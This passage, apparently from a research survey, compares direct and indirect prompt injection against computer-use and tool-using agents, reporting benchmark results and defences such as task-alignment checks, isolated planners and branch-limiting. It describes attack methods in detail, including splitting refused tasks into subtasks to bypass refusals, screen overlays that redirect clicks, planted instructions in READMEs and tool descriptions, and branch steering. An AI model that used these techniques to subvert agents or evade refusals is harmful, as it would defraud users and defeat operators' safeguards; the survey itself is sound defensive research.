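When the researchers rewrote the requests to be openly malicious, success rates fell substantially. When Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step, whichever version they received. This suggests that they check for danger mainly when they first see a task and rarely reconsider later. If so, they are most likely to catch a direct attack that openly asks for harm, while one that changes only an account number would probably pass. An indirect attack often appears after that initial check.

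Another experiment tested what happens when an agent sees only part of a task. A step such as typing a username looks harmless to a model that hasn't been told its purpose. The experiment used CoAct-1, a system in which one model divides the task into subtasks and another operates the screen. With GPT-5 dividing the work and Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the success rate was 92.7%, compared with 73.0% for Sonnet 4.5 alone. The researchers then took 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had consistently refused on its own and gave it the subtasks in place of the user's request. The rate of harm rose from 27.9% to 79.1%. The starting rate wasn't zero because Sonnet 4.5 accepted some of the tasks when it saw them again.

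Some failures occurred even after the agent had read or identified the harmful content. Opus 4.5 read an abusive message in full and forwarded it anyway, and it wrote a strategy guide for a site it had identified as a gambling site. It is debatable whether these are safety failures. A user who asks an agent to forward a message may not know it is abusive, or may have written it. The first case is an accident and the second is misuse, but the agent receives the same request in both.

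### Changing the screen before the click

If the screen changes between an agent's screenshot and its click, the click can land on something the agent never saw. Programmers call this flaw "time of check to time of use". Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between screenshot and click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23.

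Xu's definition of the attack compares two moments. Suppose the agent takes its screenshot at $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and clicks at point $\mathbf{c}$ at $T_{\mathrm{act}}$. The attack succeeds if

$$\mathbf{c} \in \mathrm{box}(e^*) \text{ at } T_{\mathrm{obs}} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbf{c} \in \mathrm{box}(e_A) \text{ at } T_{\mathrm{act}}, \quad e_A \neq e^*.$$

Here $e^*$ is the button the agent meant to click, $e_A$ is something the attacker controls, and each one's box is the area it covers. The agent can press the wrong button even when it chooses the correct point.

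The attacker in this study can run an ordinary program in the user's desktop session, perhaps through a malicious app or browser extension, but can't change the agent or its prompts. Xu tried three methods, each starting one second after the screenshot. The first covered the whole screen with a new window. The second raised a hidden window over the "Place Order" button on a shopping page. The third put a transparent layer over the page, so the agent's click sent the order form to the attacker. The table gives the success rates, with 45 trials for each combination.

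| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen window | 66.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Hidden window over the button | 100.0% | 57.8% | 0.0% |
| Transparent layer over the page | 100.0% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

The hidden window worked less well on GPT-4o and not at all on Qwen3.6-plus because Xu had placed it where Claude tends to click, and the other two models clicked slightly lower. Xu expects that an attacker who adjusted the position for each model would do much better, but didn't test this. Smaller pop-ups, such as a banner in the corner, never redirected Claude's click.

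Under the working definitions, this attack is neither direct nor indirect injection, because it doesn't depend on the agent reading any instruction, so training a model to ignore planted commands wouldn't help. Xu tested a defense that takes a second screenshot just before each click and cancels the click if the screen has changed. It stopped all 180 window attacks on Claude, with no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but almost never caught the transparent layer, which left the screen looking the same.

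The attack also doesn't fit neatly into any one of the categories that Chen and colleagues use. They list slow responses as a weakness inside the agent, but here an outside attacker exploits the delay. The attack fits better in Jones and colleagues' class of deceptive interfaces, which explicitly includes timing attacks.

A program that can already run in the user's session may have easier ways to cause harm, such as copying files or submitting the form itself, which makes Xu's scenario less alarming than its success rates make it seem. But a web page can also change after it loads, and Jones and colleagues list late-appearing elements as one of the tricks a remote attacker can use. An attacker who controls only a page might therefore be able to redirect clicks on it without installing anything.

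### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

Two benchmarks described as measuring "prompt injection" can test quite different attacks. Li and colleagues examined 40 agent safety benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them: AgentHarm, which tests misuse; AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test indirect injection; and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a target.

The four rankings had a Kendall's *W* of 0.10, which indicates agreement no better than chance. *W* is 1 when all rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have little in common. Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe model on AgentHarm but apparently the safest on AgentDojo.

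Three of the four benchmarks measure different things, so the results don't show that benchmarks with the same label disagree. A model that refuses harmful requests may still follow instructions in a malicious email. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent share a category, and 10 of the 12 models scored 0.00 on InjecAgent, so its scores barely distinguish the models.

The AgentDojo scores are also suspicious. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro supposedly carried out every injected task, yet they carried out none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" value. If that value already measures successful attacks, their column shows the share of attacks that failed. They argue that the scores reflect real vulnerability because models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's settings, but the rankings would be just as consistent if the column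 were reversed.

The effect on the main result would be large. With a correction for ties,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n) - m\sum T}.$$

There are $m = 4$ rankings of the $n = 11$ models with complete results. $S$ measures how far the models' total ranks spread around their average, and $\sum T$ corrects for tied scores. The rounded scores in the paper give a *W* of about 0.19, which differs from the reported value, perhaps because Li and colleagues treated ties differently. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises *W* to about 0.56, or moderate agreement. Grok 4.20 would then be the least safe of the 11 models on every benchmark and would account for about half of the spread. The finding of no agreement is weak evidence until someone checks the column.

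Ding and colleagues make another comparison with computer-use agents. The table shows attack success rates for four agents on three benchmarks. The two open models, EvoCUA-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, had an added safety prompt.

| Agent | OS-Blind | VPI-Bench | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 94.7% | 52.1% | 37.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 92.0% | 19.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.0% | 65.3% | 9.0% |
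| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.0% | 44.3% | 9.3% |

Sonnet 4.5 looks much safer than UI-TARS on OS-Harm but much less safe on VPI-Bench. This may be because OS-Harm's score combines misuse, injection and the model's own mistakes, while VPI-Bench tests only visible injections. UI-TARS may also have lacked the skill to complete some VPI-Bench attacks. A combined score can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is a poor guide to how an agent handles any one kind of attack.

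Chang and colleagues applied their nine questions to nine prompt injection benchmarks and found that most concentrate on visible, plainly worded attacks that consist of a single piece of text, have no conditions and make no lasting change to the agent. Of the 144 possible pairs of answers to different questions, 19 didn't occur in any benchmark.

The researchers then had a model rewrite 40 cases from AgentDojo. The new attacks applied only under a stated condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an action or answer. None of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, but seven of the rewritten ones (17.5%) did. The sample is small, but both sets of attacks used the same office environment and would normally be classed as indirect prompt injection.

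## What happens when direct and indirect attacks are tested on the same agents

Ying and colleagues measured direct and indirect attacks on different tasks, so their results don't isolate the effect of the channel. Four other studies from 2026 tested both channels on the same agents. In two of them, the direct attack puts someone else's words into the user's message. In the other two, the user is the attacker, so the direct condition tests misuse. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement in their results.

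### An outsider's words in a shopper's request

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built StakeBench, a benchmark set in a simulated online shop. They tested two browser agents, Browser Use and NanoBrowser, each with GPT-5 and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. NanoBrowser is a browser extension that divides the work between a planning module and a navigation module.

The attacker is an outsider in both kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the attacker replaces the user's request or adds text to it. One such attack uses a fake notice from the shop, which says that payment confirmation is down, and gets the agent to post the user's order details in a public product review. In an indirect attack, the attacker leaves the user's request unchanged and puts the text in a product review.

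The direct condition is therefore close to direct task injection as defined here, and the user is often the victim. Wang and colleagues include it only for comparison, because it gives the attacker more access than a reviewer or seller would have.

The benchmark runs each of its 9 direct and 13 indirect attack templates three times in each of 12 product categories. That makes 324 direct and 468 indirect runs for each pairing of agent and model, and 3,168 runs across all pairings. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action, such as completing a purchase. GPT-5 judged the runs, although it was also one of the models tested. It agreed with human reviewers on 90.66% of the success labels they checked.

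| Agent and model | Indirect | Direct | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.67% | 79.01% | 37.3 |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 85.80% | 17.2 |
| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 52.99% | 92.28% | 39.3 |
| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 76.85% | 23.0 |

Direct attacks worked more often than indirect ones in all four pairings, and the gap was about twice as wide with GPT-5 as with Gemini. GPT-5 may distinguish more sharply between its user and a stranger who writes a review.

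These averages combine different attacks, so the next table compares attacks with similar aims. Each cell gives the indirect rate and then the direct rate, in percent. Where the benchmark has two templates for an attack, the rate is their average.

| Attacker's aim | NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | NanoBrowser, Gemini | Browser Use, GPT-5 | Browser Use, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased product assessment | 100.0 / 100.0 | 94.4 / 83.3 | 100.0 / 91.7 | 75.0 / 91.7 |
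| A cancelled purchase | 76.4 / 100.0 | 80.6 / 94.4 | 88.9 / 100.0 | 70.8 / 100.0 |
| A bad review of a seller | 38.9 / 91.7 | 61.1 / 100.0 | 5.6 / 100.0 | 58.3 / 91.7 |
| Duplicate orders | 0.0 / 100.0 | 55.6 / 41.7 | 33.3 / 97.2 | 27.8 / 8.3 |

Whether the attack was direct or indirect made little difference when the attacker wanted a biased assessment, presumably because agents that consult reviews are meant to be influenced by them. It made a very large difference when the attacker wanted Browser Use with GPT-5 to post a bad review. With Gemini, planted text produced duplicate orders more often than a direct instruction did, so direct attacks aren't always stronger. Each template had only 36 runs per pairing, so small differences in the table may be noise.

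The user's own wording also raised some of the indirect rates. In one template, the user authorized buying a different product if the reviews recommended one, and Browser Use with GPT-5 bought the attacker's product in all 36 runs. Zhang and colleagues might call this misinformation, since the user let the reviews decide. In a separate test of a purchase attack, Wang and colleagues removed the user's permission to complete transactions with the account's saved details, and the attack's success rate fell from 77.78% to 65.97%. When they instead removed the urgent wording from the task, it fell to 61.11%.

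An indirect attack also works better when its goal fits the user's task. Browser Use bought the attacker's product in 70.83% of runs when the product belonged to the category the user wanted, and in 30.56% when it didn't. A direct attack depends less on this fit, because the agent reads the attacker's words as part of the user's request.

An agent can also check planted text against the content around it. Wang and colleagues took a review meant to make the agent cancel a purchase and changed only its star rating, so that it contradicted the text. GPT-5's failure rate dropped from 55.56% to 19.44%, while Gemini's stayed at 86.11%. This check offers little lasting protection, because a real attacker would choose a matching rating.

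StakeBench measures damage to the user's task only for indirect attacks, which disrupted it in 19.23% to 45.30% of runs. Wang and colleagues reason that a direct attack leaves no legitimate request to compare the result with. That is true if the attacker writes the whole message, but if the attacker only adds a sentence, the manager's original request to pay Marlow Print is still there, and it would be useful to know whether the agent still pays.

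### A user who asks for harm

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) treated the user as the attacker in direct attacks. DTap imitates more than 50 services and systems in 14 domains, including Gmail, PayPal, Windows and macOS. Each agent faced 1,878 direct and 1,998 indirect attacks.

In a direct attack, the user asks for something harmful, sometimes helped by planted content. In an indirect attack, the user's request is harmless, but a third party has planted text in the environment, a tool description or a skill. A program then checks the simulated systems, and the attack counts as successful only if it fully achieved the harmful goal.

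The table gives the indirect rate and then the direct rate, in percent. The OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's ADK are kits for building agents, Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenClaw is a personal assistant that can operate a computer.

| Software and model | All domains | Windows | macOS | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0 / 51.0 | 10.6 / 47.9 | 26.7 / 30.4 | 42.9 / 29.2 |
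| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7 / 58.8 | 13.0 / 44.6 | 38.8 / 40.4 | 24.8 / 20.3 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5 / 46.5 | 14.7 / 33.3 | 18.3 / 20.0 | 41.3 / 10.0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2 / 26.9 | 7.7 / 21.7 | 20.4 / 18.3 | 4.5 / 20.0 |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7 / 47.9 | 13.9 / 38.8 | 34.6 / 30.4 | 62.2 / 35.3 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7 / 28.9 | 2.1 / 14.2 | 0.0 / 6.3 | 17.5 / 20.2 |
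| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6 / 38.6 | 9.6 / 31.7 | 26.7 / 26.2 | 27.6 / 22.8 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7 / 59.6 | 5.6 / 33.3 | 0.0 / 10.4 | 29.7 / 27.7 |

Seven of the eight agents were more vulnerable overall to direct attacks than to indirect ones, by 1.7 to 18.0 percentage points. Chen and colleagues describe the gap as "over 20%", which is true for five of those seven agents, and only if the gap is measured as a relative increase.

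The results differ by domain. On Windows, every agent was more vulnerable to direct attacks than to indirect ones. On macOS, most agents were about equally vulnerable to both. In the browser domain, six of the eight agents were more vulnerable to indirect attacks, the opposite of the StakeBench result. The direct attacks in StakeBench are mostly requests for things a shopper might want, such as cancelling an order. DTap's hostile user asks for things the agent should refuse, and a model's safety training can help it do so.

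Two agents resisted every indirect attack on macOS, but probably for different reasons. OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 completed 91.7% of legitimate macOS tasks, so it was capable enough to do harmful ones too. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro it completed only 33.1%, so it may have failed to carry out some of the attacks. These agents connected to the simulated systems through tools, so the results may not apply to agents that work from screenshots.

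Google's ADK with Gemini 3 Pro was the only agent against which indirect attacks succeeded more often overall than direct ones. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that it filters harmful requests from users but is weaker against outside content. Their success rates for attacks that used a single location, shown in the table, suggest a narrower explanation.

| Agent | User's prompt | Tool description | Skill | Environment |
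|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 49.3% | 41.7% | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% | 31.4% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 63.4% | 83.3% | 26.7% |

Like the other two agents, Google's was less vulnerable to text in the environment than to text in the prompt. Its high rate for indirect attacks comes partly from attacks through tool descriptions and skills, which DTap counts as indirect. Under the working definition, a skill that the agent treats as its orders belongs to the task channel, so some of these attacks would count as direct.

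How the team chose its attacks also limits the comparison. The agents refused almost all of the harmful goals when users stated them plainly, so an automated attacker rewrote each attack up to ten times against a stand-in agent running GPT-5.1. The researchers kept the attacks that worked and replayed them on all eight agents. Because these direct and indirect attacks had already succeeded against GPT-5.1, the table shows how well they transfer to other agents. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may look especially weak because they resemble the model used to select the attacks.

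The software around a model affected how often both kinds of attack succeeded. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's kit to OpenClaw lowered the success rate of direct attacks from 58.8% to 38.6% and that of indirect attacks from 46.7% to 35.6%, while the share of legitimate tasks it completed fell by only two percentage points.

*AgentCanary* also tests both harmful requests from a hostile user and attacks through planted text. It runs twelve models in three kinds of agent software, with real tools and prepared inboxes, web pages and financial accounts. Of its 496 tasks, 46 are direct attacks and 181 are indirect. The rest start from a poisoned skill, a contaminated memory or an ambiguous request with no attacker.

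The framework separately scores whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent recognized the danger, and whether it completed the legitimate work. Its main finding is that agents often reach a safe outcome without recognizing the attack. Risk also varied sharply with where the attack entered, and the most damaging attacks worked through saved state or long chains of steps. The direct and indirect tasks have different goals and wording, so a gap between their scores wouldn't show the effect of the channel alone.

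### The same instruction in different places

To isolate that effect, researchers have to put the same instruction in different places and keep everything else the same. Guo, Liu and colleagues did this in *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), testing 36 surfaces, including project files, web pages, calendar entries, chat messages and the memo line of a bank transfer. They used 30 long tasks in coding, office work and general tool use, and 24 attacker tasks. Scripts checked whether each attack succeeded, and the success rates count only runs in which the agent had retrieved the attacker's text.

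Most of the study compares indirect attacks with one another, but an additional experiment covers the task channel. Guo and colleagues added the same instruction to the end of the user's message and, separately, to the description of the tool that runs commands. The first is almost exactly what this report calls direct task injection, since an honest request is followed by an instruction the user didn't intend. The table gives the percentage success rates against GPT-5.4 for six of the seven instructions in the coding tests. A README file introduces a project, and a TODO file lists unfinished work.

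| Attacker's instruction | User's message | Tool description | README | TODO | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a list of every project file | 100 | 100 | 86 | 61 | 19 | 30 |
| Add insecure database code | 100 | 97 | 79 | 59 | 11 | 28 |
| Copy the system's account file | 100 | 100 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Write a biased scholarship program | 100 | 100 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Turn a common command into one that deletes everything | 67 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
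| Delete the system's account file | 66 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This comparison is the clearest evidence that the channel affects whether an agent follows a harmful instruction. GPT-5.4 copied the account file every time the instruction was in the user's message, but only 17% of the time when it was in a README. The agent had read the instruction in both cases, and the harm was the same. Averaged over these six instructions, the compliance rate was 89% in the user's message, 30% in a README and 7% in a code file.

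Success also depended on what the instruction asked for. The two most destructive instructions failed against GPT-5.4 about a third of the time, even when they were in the user's message. For five of the six instructions, placing them in the tool description worked at least as well as placing them in the user's message, which agrees with DTap's results. Someone who can edit a tool's description may have roughly as much control over the agent as its user does.

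The comparison covers only one model, working on code without a screen, and one wording of the attack. A computer-use agent that reads an email in a screenshot might distinguish the user's instructions from a stranger's differently.

Among the indirect surfaces, GPT-5.4 followed instructions in documentation 2.6 times as often on average as in code or data files. People write README and TODO files partly to tell others what to do, so an instruction looks more natural there than in a data file. But the average mostly reflects the first two instructions in the table, and for the biased scholarship program, code files worked better than documentation.

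Guo and colleagues call this the "trust region effect", meaning that agents behave as if they trust some parts of their surroundings more than others. The researchers infer this trust from the agents' behavior, since they didn't examine the models' internal workings.

The pattern varied from agent to agent. GPT-4o followed 55–64% of instructions in web pages and reviews but only 19–36% of those in emails. Cao and colleagues had found the opposite for two computer-use agents, though their study didn't isolate the effect of the surface. The two studies tested different models, so neither gives a ranking of surfaces that applies to every agent.

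Position within a surface had a smaller effect. GPT-4o followed 51.2% of instructions at the end of a surface and 39.5% of those at the start. In a separate test of 1,440 runs, GPT-5.4 was about equally vulnerable whether it read the affected surface first, last or in between.

The choice of model mattered far more. With the same fixed wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 67.0% of planted instructions in coding tasks and 65.3% in office work. Claude Opus 5 followed none in coding and 2.6% in office work, and GPT-5.6 followed 0.6% in coding and none in office work.

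### Planted text that the agent never reads

A direct instruction is always in front of the agent, whereas a planted one may go unread. Raw success rates hide this difference.

Here is an invented example. Researchers plant an instruction in an email and run an office agent 100 times. The agent opens the email in 60 runs and carries out the instruction in 15 of them. The raw attack success rate is 15%, but the rate among runs in which the agent saw the text is 25%:

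$$\frac{15}{100} = \frac{60}{100} \times \frac{15}{60}.$$

Suppose the researchers then put the same instruction in the manager's request, and the agent carries it out in 25 of 100 runs. Once the agent has read the instruction, it follows it at the same rate on both routes, but the raw rates of 25% for the direct attack and 15% for the indirect one make it seem better at resisting planted instructions.

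For indirect attacks, a company estimating its losses needs the 15% figure, because an unopened email does no harm. The 25% figure is for developers who want to know how well the model recognizes a stranger's instructions.

Real agents can differ widely in what they read. Guo and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of its coding runs, but opened code and data files in 77–88%. When it did read an instruction in the documentation, it usually obeyed. The attack success rate across all runs would therefore have made the documentation look safe, while the rate among runs where the agent read the instruction is based on very few runs.

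Wang and colleagues measured the effect by changing where the agent started. An attack that steered purchases succeeded against Browser Use in 97.2% of runs when the agent started at the planted text and 70.8% when it started at the shop's home page. Their inspection of the runs suggests that the agent often made mistakes before it reached the text. If that explains the whole drop, the agent reached the text in about 73% (70.8/97.2) of the runs that started at the home page.

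That figure allows a rough correction to the StakeBench results for Browser Use. If all the planted texts went unread equally often, its indirect rate given exposure would be about 73% with GPT-5 and 74% with Gemini, compared with direct rates of 92% and 77%. Exposure could then explain nearly all of the gap with Gemini but only about half with GPT-5. The assumption is strong because the 73% comes from a single kind of attack.

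Counting only the runs in which the agent saw the injected text still doesn't make a comparison perfectly fair. An agent that opens an obscure file may be working more thoroughly than usual, or doing a task that makes the file seem important. Either could affect how it treats an instruction in that file. The most reliable design puts the text where the agent will encounter it in every run.

### Refusing harm and disregarding strangers

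Even with equal exposure, direct and indirect tests can measure different abilities. When DTap or *AgentCanary* sends a harmful request as the user, the agent has to recognize that it shouldn't carry it out for anyone, or at least not without further authorization. When the same studies plant text in an email, the agent has to recognize that the email's author has no right to give it orders.

In the invoice run, the manager has the authority to instruct the agent, but the agent should still refuse to forge an invoice. An emailed request to forward last year's payment records may be acceptable in itself but come from someone without that authority. The manager could properly make the same request, perhaps for an audit, and the agent should then carry it out. A model may recognize a harmful request but not an unauthorized one, or the reverse, so it can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

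Neither test is very informative about an attack in which an outsider adds a different account number to the manager's request, because the payment looks harmless and the text is in the user's own message. The closest experiments described here are the direct attacks in StakeBench and the altered user messages in the placement study, and they had some of the highest success rates.

Failed attacks also need careful interpretation, because an agent can fail to carry out an instruction in several ways. Guo and colleagues sorted the failures in their tool-use tests, again counting only runs in which the agent had read the text. They classed a failure as ignoring if the agent neither acted on the instruction nor objected to it, and as refusing if it explicitly rejected the instruction or flagged it as suspicious.

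| How the attack failed | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored the instruction | 81.3% | 66.8% |
| The agent refused it | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| The agent tried to carry it out and failed | 18.0% | 0.0% |

In most failed attacks, then, the agent didn't mention the attack. For a single task, that can be a good outcome. If the manager's agent pays Marlow Print and ignores a fraudulent email, the company loses nothing. But nobody learns that a fraudster has been writing to the company, and the next agent to open the inbox may be easier to fool. If the agent mentions the email when it refuses, the manager can delete it.

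When an agent stays silent, it is also hard to tell why it was safe. It may have judged that the sender had no authority, or it may have focused on the invoice and never considered the email. *AgentCanary* therefore scores recognition separately from outcome.

A refusal can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues often saw agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits carry out a harmful action and only then refuse. They suspect the cause is batching, in which the model requests several actions at once and cannot reconsider between them. A judge that read only the final reply would record a refusal, even though the agent had already sent money or deleted a file.

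An agent that ignores one wording may obey another. Guo and colleagues trained a small model against GPT-4o to write and place planted instructions, then tested its attacks on GPT-5.4 in 30 new cases. Three standard wordings never worked, even when put in the same places. The trained attacker succeeded in 33.3% of cases, with text that imitated the start of a new user message and then repeated the user's real task with one extra step. This text arrived through the observation channel but was written to look as if it had come through the task channel.

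## Which defences work against which route

A defence needs a trusted input to recognize an attack. Most defences for agents use the user's request for this, and treat whatever the agent reads afterwards as possibly hostile. This works against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker can't change what the user typed, but it fails when the attacker's words are in the request itself.

### Comparing actions with the request

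A task-alignment check compares what the agent is about to do with the user's task. Jia and colleagues published an early one, Task Shield, in 2024. The later paper *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* describes the check as a gate that blocks actions unless they contribute to the task, while *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores tool results against the task.

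*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* trains the agent's own model to make the comparison. After each tool result, the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Training rewards reasoning that meets two conditions:

- It points out anything in the latest result that tries to redirect the agent.
- It shows that the next tool calls follow from the user's task alone.

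The argument for this method is that an attacker can keep rewording planted text until it gets past a filter that looks for suspicious wording, but can't reword the task. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on examples of attacks. Unfamiliar kinds of attack then succeeded 19.6% of the time. Adding the reasoning step cut this to 4.19%. It also raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 49.5% to 54.6%, still below the untrained model's 61.9%.

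Attacks whose text is revised in response to a defence usually succeed much more often than fixed attacks, but six such methods averaged success rates of only 2.92% and 3.75% against the two fully trained models.

Now suppose an attacker wants the office manager's agent to send £1,240 to a second account. Let $A(a, I_u)$ be 1 if the action $a$ serves the request $I_u$, and 0 if it doesn't. If the attacker plants the order in an email, the manager's request mentions only Marlow Print, so the check blocks the payment. If the attacker adds the order to the request, the check approves the same payment:

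$$A(a_{\mathrm{adv}}, I_u) = 0, \qquad A(a_{\mathrm{adv}}, I_u \oplus \delta_{\mathrm{dir}}) = 1.$$

A more accurate check wouldn't help, because a model that is better at comparing actions with the request will approve the attacker's payment more reliably. The paper's threat model excludes this case, since its attacker can write to anything the agent retrieves but cannot modify the user's task.

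### When a defence removes what the task needs

If applied strictly, the second training condition would also rule out the legitimate invoice run, because the account number comes from the email and not from the manager. A useful defence therefore has to let some outside text influence the agent.

Mavali and colleagues built the Task Alignment Benchmark to test this. They adapted 89 command-line tasks by removing a necessary detail from each request and putting it somewhere the agent would normally look, next to an irrelevant instruction. In one task, the agent has to recover data from a damaged database. A note explains what is wrong with the database and how many records it should contain, but also tells the agent to save the operating system's kernel version. The agent needs the first part of the note (the cue) and should ignore the second (the distractor).

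The score multiplies two rates:

$$T = U \times R.$$

$U$ is how often the agent completes a task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it can complete from full instructions. $R$ is how often it ignores a distractor it has seen. GPT-5.5 scored 85% on $U$ but 27% on $R$, and the product of the two gives an overall score of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77% on $U$ and 94% on $R$, for an overall score of 72%. GPT-5.5 was slightly better at the original tasks, so its low overall score reflects its tendency to follow instructions it encountered along the way.

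The researchers then added six prompt injection defences to three models. With all six, the agents followed fewer distractors but also completed fewer tasks. The clearest case was SIC, a filter that rewrites tool output to remove instructions. With GPT-5.4 mini, it cut the share of runs in which the agent followed the distractor from 65% to 3%, but it also removed the cues, and the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 1%.

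With Task Shield, that model did much better, following 7% of distractors and completing 33% of tasks. The improvement didn't carry over to the other two models. Mavali and colleagues suggest that this is because Task Shield relies on the defended model to judge relevance, and so works only if that model judges it well.

These results show that a low attack success rate can come from a defence that would also stop the manager's agent from reading the invoice. They don't show how often the agents would obey a fraudster, because the distractors were harmless and there was no attacker.

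### Planning before looking at the screen

A stricter approach keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti and colleagues did this for tool-using agents with a system called CaMeL, and Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted it to computer use in January 2026.

The adapted system has two models. The planner reads the user's request and never sees the screen. Before the agent does anything, the planner writes a complete program for the task, with branches for the different things the screen might show. The second model looks at the screen and answers questions that the program puts to it, but it can't change the program. In the invoice run, this would go roughly as follows:

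1. The planner receives the manager's request and writes the program.
2. The program opens the mail application and has the second model describe the screen.
3. A separate call compares the description with a prediction, such as that the inbox is open, and returns true or false. The program uses the answer to choose a branch.
4. The second model finds Marlow Print's message, and the program clicks on it.
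5. The second model reads out the amount and the account number, and the program types them into the bank's payment form.

If a fraudster's email asks for last year's payment records, the second model may read the request and even treat it as an instruction, but the agent can't send the records because the program has no step for sending files. Foerster and colleagues use the term control-flow integrity for the guarantee that the agent can take only the actions the planner wrote, under the conditions the planner set. Unlike the protection a model gets from training, this guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is.

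Planning is difficult because the planner has to anticipate everything. Plans for desktop tasks averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for the office tasks in AgentDojo, where agents call defined functions. The agent used only about half of the steps in any one run.

This makes the agent less capable. Foerster and colleagues report that the system keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a collection of realistic desktop tasks. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation. The isolated agent completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Allowing five attempts is generous for an agent that pays invoices, because someone would have to identify the successful attempt and undo the others.

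With UI-TARS, a small open model, the isolated agent seemed to beat the unprotected one, by 29.0% to 24.4%. That result allowed three attempts per task, and the isolated agent's rate would be about 22% if only first attempts counted.

#### Branch steering

The plan fixes which actions are possible, but the agent chooses among them based on the second model's reading of the screen. In branch steering, an attacker uses false visual cues to make the agent take a dangerous branch that is already in the plan.

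Websites often show cookie notices, so most plans include a step to find and close one. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The second model returned the advertisement's position, the program clicked there, and the browser opened the attacker's site. The attacker gave the agent no instructions, and every action was in the plan.

Another attack made small changes to the pixels of an advertisement. The changes caused the second model to return the advertisement's position when the program requested the position of something else on the page.

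One of the two safeguards tested compared the second model's answer with the page's underlying code. It caught the fake notice in a simple image advertisement, where the code labelled the frame as advertising, but missed it in an interactive one, where the attacker could replace the label. The other safeguard had an independent model check the answer. It couldn't catch fake cookie notices without also blocking legitimate actions, and it missed the altered pixels even in its strictest setting.

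Some branches are harder to steer than others. Closing a cookie notice takes one false answer, whereas Foerster and colleagues expect that redirecting a transfer of funds would take several coordinated ones. In the invoice run, however, an attacker who can send a convincing false invoice doesn't need to steer any branch, because the second model would read the wrong account number from the invoice and the program would type it in.

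A direct attack bypasses this defence entirely. The threat model assumes that the attacker cannot reach the planner, but an attacker who adds a sentence to the manager's request reaches the planner directly. The planner would write the attacker's account number into the program, and the isolation would then protect that program from interference. An ordinary agent might notice that the invoice shows a different number, but a planner that never sees the invoice can't, unless it happened to include a step that compares the two.

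### Limiting what each branch can do

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a remedy called COBRA. It keeps the blind planner and adds limits to every branch of the plan, such as the websites the branch may contact, the operations it may perform there and the values it may send. The planner sets these limits before the agent sees any outside text.

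Clicks are hard to police because the same click might close a window or approve a payment. COBRA therefore checks the web requests and tool calls that clicks produce. If the agent clicks on a fake cookie notice, its browser tries to contact the attacker's site. A proxy between the browser and the internet blocks the request because the current branch doesn't permit that site.

To limit operations within a site, COBRA needs a sitemap, which describes the site's operations and the information each one sends. The user approves the sitemap once, and COBRA stops if anyone changes it later. Without a sitemap, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts.

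Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks with 199 attack cases that they built for the test, and no attack succeeded against it. On the 74 cases that other agents could also run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against the earlier isolated design. COBRA kept 97% of the earlier design's performance on ordinary tasks.

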